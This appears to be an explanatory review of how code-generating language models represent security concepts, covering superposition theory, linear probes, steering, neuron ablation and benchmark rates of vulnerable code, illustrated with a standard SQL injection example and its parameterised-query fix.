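# Sparse autoencoders and security concepts in code-generating language models

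## Code models, insecure code and the activations inside a model

A code-generating language model is a neural network that writes code, either from a description in ordinary language or by continuing existing code. Much of the code these models write works but has vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Researchers can use them to look for where a code model represents the difference between safe and unsafe code, and perhaps to change what the model writes.

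### How a transformer writes code

Nearly all code models are transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so a line such as `cursor.execute(query)` is perhaps half a dozen tokens. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download and inspect, each list has 4,096 numbers. The list then passes through the model's 32 layers, each of which reads it and adds to its numbers. This running list is the *residual stream*. Its state at one layer, for one token, is an *activation vector*, and each of its 4,096 numbers is a *coordinate*.

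Each layer makes two additions. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at `execute` can carry something about where the variable `query` came from. A feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, write the two steps as follows, with aₗ for the activation vector after layer l and h for an attention head:

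a′ = aₗ₋₁ + Σ h(aₗ₋₁)

aₗ = a′ + MLP(a′)

The *neurons* are in the feed-forward network, and Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of a′ and applies a nonlinear function to get one number, the neuron's activation. It then adds its fixed list of output weights, multiplied by this number, to the residual stream. A neuron therefore usually changes many coordinates of the residual stream, each of which also receives contributions from many other neurons. Papers sometimes call these coordinates "neurons" too, which causes confusion.

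After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A single pick can affect whether a program is secure. For example, after `WHERE name = ` in a database query, likely next tokens include a quotation mark, if a variable will be pasted into the query, and a question mark, which is a placeholder for a value supplied later.

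### A weakness that ordinary tests miss

A security weakness is a flaw that lets someone who deliberately chooses the input make a program do what its developer never meant to allow. Unlike a functional bug, which makes a program do the wrong thing in normal use, a security weakness may never show up in normal use. The standard catalogue of such flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE number denotes a type of weakness, not a particular hole in a particular program, as Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi (2026) point out in *JevVibe*. For example, CWE-89, SQL injection, covers flaws in which outside input becomes part of a database command.

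Here is CWE-89 in Python, followed by the usual remedy:

```python
# insecure: joins strings
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)

# secure: uses a placeholder
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

If `name` is `alice`, both versions return Alice's record. If a visitor instead types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field, the first version builds the command `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Its condition is true for every row, so the visitor receives the whole table. The second version sends the command and the value separately, so the database looks for a user with that string as a name and finds nobody.

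Two pieces of code like these, which differ, as far as possible, only in whether they are secure, form a *contrastive pair*. These two also differ in punctuation, in the number of arguments to `execute`, and in how they handle a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe crashes the first version. A method that tells the two apart may be detecting any of these differences.

### How researchers measure insecure code

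Static analysers inspect source code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, turns a program into a database that includes how data flows through the program, then runs queries on it. To catch the insecure version above, a query would look for a path from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to `cursor.execute`, with no step in between that makes the input harmless.

Static analysis tools such as CodeQL miss many vulnerabilities. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven assistants of the GPT-4o generation, and CodeQL found no SQL injection in any of the 567 answers. When they had GPT-4o check the same answers, it flagged 51 cases, including a query that inserted outside input by plain string substitution. This may be because the snippets had no surrounding application, which left CodeQL without a source of untrusted input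 it could recognise. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), reports that the SecurityEval benchmark's creators tested older code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and found the weakness they were looking for in 18.46% of samples with CodeQL and 73.84% by hand.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the most extreme result. It used a mathematical solver to find concrete input values that trigger a flaw, most often a multiplication that overflows when a C program calculates how much memory to reserve. CodeQL detected none of the 90 cases the solver had confirmed. This figure should be treated with some care because Blain and Noiseux run the company that makes the competing analyser. Their solver also assumes that the size can take any value, which leaves open whether an attacker could set it in the finished program.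 CodeQL will have missed real flaws in some of these cases, but its failure to report others may be reasonable.

The alternative is to run the program. Unit tests check that it does its job, and a second set of tests attacks it, for instance by sending the malicious name above and checking whether other users' records come back. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed one proves little because no test suite covers every malicious input. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, therefore treat such test results as an upper bound on security. The tests also have to check the program's behaviour rather than its source text. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, rewrote a collection of existing security tests after finding that a program could pass some of them by containing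 the right comment.

Security tests alone make a poor score, because a program that does nothing passes all of them. Researchers therefore report a joint rate, the share of attempts that pass the functional tests and the security tests together. Santos de Moura and colleagues draw n programs per task, of which p work and b both work and resist the attack. The chance that at least one of k attempts is both working and secure is then

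func-sec@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single attempt this reduces to b/n. Putting p in place of b gives func@k, the same chance for code that merely works, and the difference between the two is the *functionality-security gap*. A related figure, (p − b)/p, is the share of working programs that are insecure.

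### How often current models write vulnerable code

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and told the models only what the code should do. Six coding agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, and code that was both working and secure in 16.4% to 25.1%. On the SQL injection tasks, pooled across the six agents, 81.9% of attempts worked and 19.4% both worked and were secure, so about three in four working programs still had the vulnerability.

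These rates are not estimates for everyday programming, because most of the vulnerabilities came from a public collection and the researchers drew the hardest ones first. On CWEval, a set of 119 short single-function tasks, Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a gap of 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best and worst of the newest flagship models in their study. On the harder benchmark, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is 64 points. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a finding by the security software company Veracode that code from more than a hundred models failed 44% of security tests. At the low end, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub that detected a CWE in 12.1% of them. Many ordinary files do nothing that an attacker could exploit, and a scan finds only what its rules cover. A model's vulnerability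 rate therefore depends on the tasks and on how the code is checked.

The type of weakness matters as much as the model. Wu and colleagues found the highest joint rate, 34.3%, for memory errors, probably because the defence is a bounds check that careful code contains anyway. The joint rate fell to 0.7% where the defence is an unwritten policy, such as which data a response may reveal. The programming language sometimes determines whether the code is secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working Go programs that verify a signed token did so incorrectly, against 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it decodes a token. A model can thus write secure code without representing anything about security, which complicates labelling activations by the code the model produced.

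There is also evidence that models often fail to apply security knowledge they have. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one point. Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing functions in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results fell by 35.4 points on average. Asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, three of the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Blain and Noiseux got a similar result with older models, in 70 of 89 cases.

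Spotting a flaw in finished code is easier than avoiding it, so these reviews do not establish that the model represented the flaw internally while writing the code. Testing that requires examining the model's activations, which requires access to its weights. Most of this research therefore uses open models much smaller than those in the benchmarks above.

### Features, directions and the basic tools

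A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "user input reaches a database query". A *direction* is a vector in activation space, so it has as many entries as an activation vector. If d is a direction of length one, the dot product a · d measures how far the activation vector a extends along d.

The *linear representation hypothesis* connects the two. It holds that models store features as directions, so that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum:

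a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present at this token. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Wendlinger and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims: that one can describe a network's activity in terms of separately understandable features, and that each feature is a direction. Both claims have considerable empirical support, but they remain assumptions, and every tool that relies on them could miss a concept that a model stores in a more tangled way.

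The simplest way to find a direction for security starts from many contrastive pairs. A researcher runs all the code through the model, records the activation vectors at one layer, and subtracts the average for the insecure examples from the average for the secure ones. The result is the *mean-difference direction*:

v = mean of a over secure examples − mean of a over insecure examples

Details that vary at random from pair to pair, such as table names, tend to cancel out, while consistent differences remain. If all the pairs were like the SQL example, v might represent question marks and plus signs as much as safety, so good datasets mix many weaknesses and coding styles.

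A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to predict a label. In its usual form it computes

p(secure) = σ(w · a + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. If the probe does well on code it has not seen, information that separates the two labels is present in the activations and easy to read off. It does not follow that the model uses that information when it writes.

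*Steering* tests for use more directly. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector at some layer:

aₗ ← aₗ + αv

A positive α pushes towards the secure side and a negative α towards the insecure side. If the generated code becomes safer or less safe accordingly, the direction has some causal influence on the output. The joint rate is needed here too, because a strong enough push can produce code that doesn't run.

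Mean-difference directions and probes require a researcher to choose and label a concept first, so they don't show how the model itself divides up its knowledge of code. Single coordinates and neurons often don't correspond to single features, because a model represents more features than it has neurons and the features overlap, which is known as superposition. Sparse autoencoders learn a different set of candidate units without any security labels. It is still an open question which units inside the model, if any, correspond to security concepts.

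## Superposition: why one neuron carries several unrelated concepts

The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron often include examples of several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. A single neuron then lies partly along many of these directions and responds to all of those features.

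A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but text has far more properties that help predict the next token. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about several of them, although these researchers presumably come up in less than one token in a million.

### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list x of n feature strengths. An entry is zero with a fixed probability, the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector a with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

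a = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀa + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Column i of the matrix W is the direction dᵢ of feature i, so a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, which is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the *importance* Iᵢ of each feature:

L = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

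Importance stands for how much a feature would help a real model with its task. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of a with dᵢ:

a · dᵢ = xᵢ|dᵢ|² + Σ xⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ), summed over all j other than i

The sum on the right is *interference*, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with dᵢ.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves roughly like

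Σ Iᵢ(1 − |dᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j

Storing another feature shrinks the left-hand sum, but once no orthogonal direction is left, it adds at least as much to the right-hand sum. So the best linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference on inactive features, and a slightly negative offset can also remove small positive interference. The remaining error comes mostly from inputs where several features are active at once, and these become rarer as sparsity rises.

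With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature adds noise to its neighbours. The network learned negative offsets to cut off this noise, and longer vectors to compensate for the signal lost to the offsets.

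### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and a single dimension. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. One has importance 1 and the other has importance I. There are three sensible choices:

- Store only the feature with importance 1. The expected loss is I·p, because the network misses the other feature whenever it is on.
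- Store only the feature with importance I, at an expected loss of p.
- Store both in opposite directions, so that a = x₁ − x₂. The network reads a positive a as one feature and a negative a as the other. This fails only when both are on, since they cancel to zero, and the expected loss is (1 + I)p².

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of equal importance, where sharing wins whenever p is below one half. With unequal importance, sharing wins when

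p/(1 − p) < I < (1 − p)/p

If each feature is on 10% of the time, the features share the dimension when I is between 1/9 and 9. Below 1/9, the network should drop the feature with importance I, and above 9, it should give that feature the whole dimension. If each feature is on 1% of the time, the range for sharing widens to between 1/99 and 99. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes, with abrupt boundaries between them. Their boundaries differ somewhat from the ones calculated here because the features in their experiments vary in strength.

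They also define how much of a dimension a feature gets:

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. The result is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. The fractions of all the features add up to at most m. In larger toy networks the features cluster at such fractions, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

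### Three security concepts in two coordinates

Suppose a model has only two coordinates for three security concepts: SQL injection, weak hashing (protecting passwords with an outdated function such as MD5) and buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory). It can store them as vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d(SQL injection) = (1, 0)

d(weak hashing) = (−1/2, √3/2) ≈ (−0.5, 0.87)

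d(buffer overflow) = (−1/2, −√3/2) ≈ (−0.5, −0.87)

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to store red, green and blue. The dot product of any two is −1/2, and each concept gets two thirds of a dimension.

The first coordinate responds to all three concepts, with 1 for SQL injection and −0.5 for each of the others. The second coordinate responds to weak hashing and buffer overflow, with opposite signs. Neither coordinate stands for a concept, and a value of −0.5 on the first fits weak hashing and buffer overflow equally well. The concepts are still recoverable from the two coordinates together. Here is the toy model's readout with the offsets at zero, with the three numbers in the order SQL injection, weak hashing, buffer overflow:

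| Active concepts | Activation vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Weak hashing | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Buffer overflow | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| SQL injection and weak hashing | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one concept is active, the readout is exact. If two are equally active, the network reads each at half strength. Code for an old login page can activate two concepts, SQL injection by inserting a name into a query and weak hashing by comparing MD5 hashes. If their strengths differ, the weaker concept can disappear. For example, SQL injection at 1 and weak hashing at 0.4 are read as 0.8 and 0.

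The simple readout causes the halving, since the vector itself still contains the information. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two of the three concepts are ever active, each vector corresponds to only one combination of strengths, so a more elaborate decoder could recover them in full. When all three can be active, no decoder can reliably recover the strengths, because different combinations can produce the same vector. All three at full strength produce the same vector as none at all, and SQL injection alone at one third produces the same vector as SQL injection at 1 with the other two at two thirds.

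Sharing a neuron works well for concepts that rarely appear in the same code. SQL injection and buffer overflow are well suited to it, because SQL injection occurs mostly in database code in languages like Python and PHP, and buffer overflow mostly in C. SQL injection and weak hashing are less suited to it because they appear together more often.

### Neurons, and other reasons for mixed responses

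Coordinates of the residual stream unsurprisingly mix concepts, because nothing ties a feature to a particular coordinate. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically. Each neuron, however, applies its nonlinear function to its own input, which makes it useful for features to line up with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested when neurons stay monosemantic by training networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic. Between those two levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature,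 while its weaker ones come from a mix of features. A researcher who labels the neuron by its top examples would therefore underestimate how polysemantic it is.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. If two features each lie on their own neuron, at right angles, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

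Chance is another cause. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature, where random starting weights can still put two features on the same neuron and training that rewards sparse activations can then keep them there. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add that noise during training can push a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup. How much each cause contributes in a real model is unknown.

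A neuron can seem to have a meaning that it doesn't have. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the examples that most strongly activate random directions form coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate trained neurons.

### How many features fit

Real models have many more dimensions than the plane, so their directions can overlap much less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine (the dot product of two vectors of length one) of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, in magnitude, compared with −0.5 in the example above.

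The number of directions that are all nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a result that usually goes under the name of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A version that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove with random directions implies that m dimensions have room for n directions with all cosines below μ whenever

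n < exp(mμ²/4)

For m = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2. Doubling the dimension squares the number, so m = 8,192 gives about 780 million directions with cosines below 0.1.

Small overlaps between features add up. If 100 random features are active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on any one readout is typically about √100/64, or 0.16, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be about 100/64, or 1.6, which is more than the signal of 1. The number of features a model can use at once therefore depends on whether the readout must work for every input or only for typical ones.

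Garg and colleagues analyse the stricter requirement that one linear readout recover every feature, to within a fixed error, for every possible combination of k active features. If there are n candidate features, a width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation vector needs a width of only about k log(n/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate features, but much faster with the number active at once.

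For a typical input, the linear readout does much better. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers random directions and a fixed set of k active features. Without noise, every readout is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula guarantees 31 active features. With a million features, it guarantees 26. Vompa's simulations suggest that the actual limits are somewhat higher.

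Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap between typical and worst cases for the toy model's own readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when features are simply on or off. The readout can correctly identify the active features when up to about m/log n random ones are on, but only up to about √m in the worst case. For the most evenly spread arrangements of directions, the worst-case limit is close to half of √m, or about 32 features in 4,096 dimensions. The two guarantees give similar numbers at this width, but a model four times as wide could handle roughly four times as many active features in the typical case and only twice as many in the worst case.

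These theorems concern well-chosen or random directions. They show that superposition could work on a large scale, but not whether training produces such an arrangement. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two features share one dimension, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however sparse they are, while the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become sparser. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the model stores and could use.

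The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model stores it. A probe for "cat" should be at right angles to the stored directions of other features, such as "happy", so that they do not affect its reading. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every feature's reading and storing directions are almost at right angles. These cases require long vectors. When vectors have length one and errors are small, the two directions nearly coincide. Still, a direction that detects vulnerable code well is not necessarily the right one to add when steering the model.

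A network needs more neurons to compute new features than to store existing ones. SQL injection, for example, is a combination of two conditions, in which text comes from outside and ends up in a database command. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of such "and" combinations. With layers of width m, the list can have at most on the order of m²/log m entries, whereas the same width can store exponentially many features. This limit applies to networks that must handle every such list, so a network that specialises in one list may need fewer neurons.

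### Evidence from real models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition as a hypothesis, and the evidence from real models is mostly indirect. Some of the clearest evidence comes from word vectors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a study in which the vector for "tie" was approximately a weighted sum of several meanings, mainly clothing and competition results.

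Other evidence comes from the output end of language models, where one matrix converts the final activation vector into a score for each token. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has coordinates, so the rows of this matrix have to overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues compared this overlap with a toy model in which the loss falls in proportion to 1/m under strong superposition. Across open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The match is encouraging, but the analysis treats each token as one feature and does not cover the intermediate layers, where a concept like SQL injection would have to be.

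The toy models also reproduce some patterns seen in real networks. Single-concept and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the share grows because later layers detect rarer things. Sparse autoencoders find many interpretable directions in language models, but this is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because their design already assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a large set.

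Measuring superposition is difficult for the same reason. In a toy model one can inspect W and count the stored features per dimension, but a real model has no such matrix to inspect. Bereska and colleagues instead train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. They then compute

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and divide F by the number of neurons. Eight equally active latents give F = 8, so a layer with four neurons would score 2, or two "effective features" per neuron. If one latent accounts for most of the activation, F is much lower.

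In toy models, this score correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined. Networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks scored no more than about 1, probably because their features are not sparse. The score is useful for comparing layers or training methods, but errors in the autoencoder distort it. For example, if the autoencoder splits one feature into five latents, F rises even though the model has not changed.

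### Features that are not single directions

The theory so far is too simple in assuming that each feature has one direction and that overlap between directions is a nuisance. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on concepts that take up several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in some language models, and other quantities vary along curves. A single direction captures only part of such a concept, and a method that looks for single directions may split it into several pieces. Security could have concepts like this too, such as how far user input has got through a series of checks, but this is speculation.

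Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, a network can place them so that they reinforce each other's readout. This produces clusters and circles like those in real language models, especially when dimensions are scarce. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together were at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was less. With even less room, the network stored only their sum.

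That last outcome matters for security because, in most code, building queries by joining strings and vulnerability to SQL injection occur together. A model with limited capacity might represent both with one direction, and then even a varied set of contrastive pairs could not separate them.

A more radical objection is that directions are the wrong unit altogether. Sid Black and colleagues argued in 2022 for using polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, instead. A network with ReLUs divides its activation space into such regions and acts as a linear function within each one. In the example with three concepts, the readout divides the plane into six wedges, according to which of the three dot products are positive. Nonzero offsets shift the boundaries, so lengthening a vector without turning it can move it into another region, where the rest of the network treats it differently. On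 this view, a direction has a stable meaning only within certain regions.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for steering, which often adds large multiples of a direction, but it is less clear that we need a new unit of analysis. The number of regions is enormous, and many current models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so their regions have no sharp boundaries. Directions may be an adequate approximation if neighbouring regions behave similarly.

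### Why rare security concepts may be hard to separate

In the toy model, rare features get little space. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. They then made one feature rarer, and the other directions moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions.

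Many specific weaknesses are probably rare in this sense. Most text is not code, and most code does not verify a signed token or calculate a memory allocation size from untrusted input. Their importance is probably low as well, because the secure and insecure versions of a program often differ in only a few tokens, and telling them apart improves the model's predictions only slightly. If the toy model carries over, security concepts should be among the most entangled features in a code model, and the model may not represent some of them separately at all. This prediction comes from theory, not from experiments on code models.

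Entanglement would be a particular problem for detection. Suppose a weakness is present at one token in 100,000, and interference from more common features pushes its readout over the alarm threshold at one token in 1,000. Even if the readout caught every real case, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each one.

There are reasons to doubt the prediction. A space with 4,096 dimensions is far less crowded than one with two, so even a rare feature could have a direction that barely overlaps with the others. Insecure code is also not rare, and a pattern such as joining strings into a query may be common enough to have a direction with little overlap. Security advisories and code reviews discuss weaknesses by name, so representing those weaknesses also helps a model predict such text. The theory may therefore apply more to individual CWEs than to "this code is unsafe", which is relevant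 in many situations. One test is whether the directions of rare weaknesses overlap more with unrelated features than those of common weaknesses do.

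## What neurons, probes and mean-difference directions show about security

Researchers can look for security concepts in a model without using a sparse autoencoder. They can find neurons and attention heads that respond differently to vulnerable code, train linear probes, or compute mean-difference directions. A sparse autoencoder is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something these simpler methods do not.

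### Neurons and heads that respond to vulnerable code

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, examined Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers and eight attention heads in each. They had it classify 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, as vulnerable or safe. They then scored each neuron n in several layers:

Sₙ = mean activation on vulnerable functions − mean activation on safe functions

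Setting the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 7 (about 0.2% of the layer) to zero cut the share of vulnerable functions that the model detected from 100% to 50.6%. Accuracy on safe functions fell only to 94.1%. Replacing the activations of layer 11 with their averages cut detection to 6.0% and accuracy on safe functions to 64.9%.

The starting figure is 100% because the paper ran these tests only on functions that the model had classified correctly. The percentages fit a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions the model got right, it had correctly labeled 35% of all vulnerable functions and 94% of all safe ones, so its usual answer was "safe". Any damage that pushes the model back toward answering "safe" would then ruin its detection of vulnerable code and leave its accuracy on safe code mostly intact. Zeroing 20 random neurons in the same layer would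 test for this, but the paper reports no such control.

They also looked at attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each head, they compared the largest weight m and the entropy H, which is high when the weights are spread evenly:

I = (m on vulnerable code − m on safe code) + ½(H on safe code − H on vulnerable code)

The five heads with the scores largest in magnitude all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49, so their attention was more concentrated on safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors". In their account, these heads detect safe patterns such as bounds checks, and the model classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none.

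One of their tests contradicts this. If a head supplies evidence of safety, disabling it should make the model label more code vulnerable. But when they disabled one of the five heads, in layer 0, the model detected only 61.5% of the vulnerable functions and still labeled 95.1% of the safe ones safe.

Code length could also explain the difference in attention. A head that spreads its weights over 1,000 tokens will usually have a lower maximum weight and higher entropy than one that spreads them over 100. The functions come from PrimeVul, a dataset from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Its safe functions include repaired versions of vulnerable functions and many unrelated functions that a security fix left unchanged. Bian, Li and colleagues found in *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) that 0.27% of the shortest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions are vulnerable,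 compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth.

Al Atiiq and colleagues used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions but report no control for length. The same problem affects their finding that vulnerable functions activate far more units, on average roughly 25,000 to 220,000 per layer, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Totals this large are presumably counted across all the tokens in a function, so a longer function would have a higher total.

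Function length can strongly affect how a model scores code for vulnerabilities. Bian and colleagues tested four code models, trained on PrimeVul to detect vulnerabilities, on 133 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions in which the fix had made the function longer. The models gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score in only 12% to 28% of pairs. When the researchers added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer than the fixed one, the range rose to 59% to 91%. Gemma-2-2b had no such training and may not rely on length when it classifies code. But Al Atiiq and colleagues used PrimeVul's labels to select the heads and neurons, so they may have selected ones that respond to long functions.

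Even if the 20 neurons respond to vulnerabilities, this would not contradict superposition, because they may also respond to unrelated concepts. Ruling that out would require checking their activations on many other kinds of text. Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the neurons as polysemantic and suggest using sparse autoencoders to separate their meanings.

### A direction for secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues instead looked for a direction, in six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. In multiple-choice prompts, they showed each model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one it chose. They appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation vector there and computed the mean-difference direction from these vectors. The secure version was (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter mostly cancelled out.

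This puts the whole contrast into one token, so researchers don't have to decide where in a program to measure. But the direction comes from a model choosing between two finished programs, which is a different task from writing one.

The directions for different programming languages turned out to be similar. These are their cosines at layer 15, with the cosine between security and functional correctness in the last column:

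| Model | Python and C++ | Python and Java | C++ and Java | Security and correctness (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Code Llama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The cosines between the security directions for different languages are far above those of random directions, so the similarity is not due to chance. Wendlinger and colleagues used the same question format to build the correctness direction from working programs and copies with a subtle bug. The correctness direction is much less similar to the security direction, so the format doesn't explain the similarity between languages either. This is also evidence against the idea that the security direction just represents "better code", although the correctness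 and security directions overlap considerably in DeepSeek-Coder.

The direction still depends on which examples are used. For Llama 3.1, directions from three different sets of Python pairs had cosines of only 0.58 to 0.75 with one another, no higher than those between directions from different languages.

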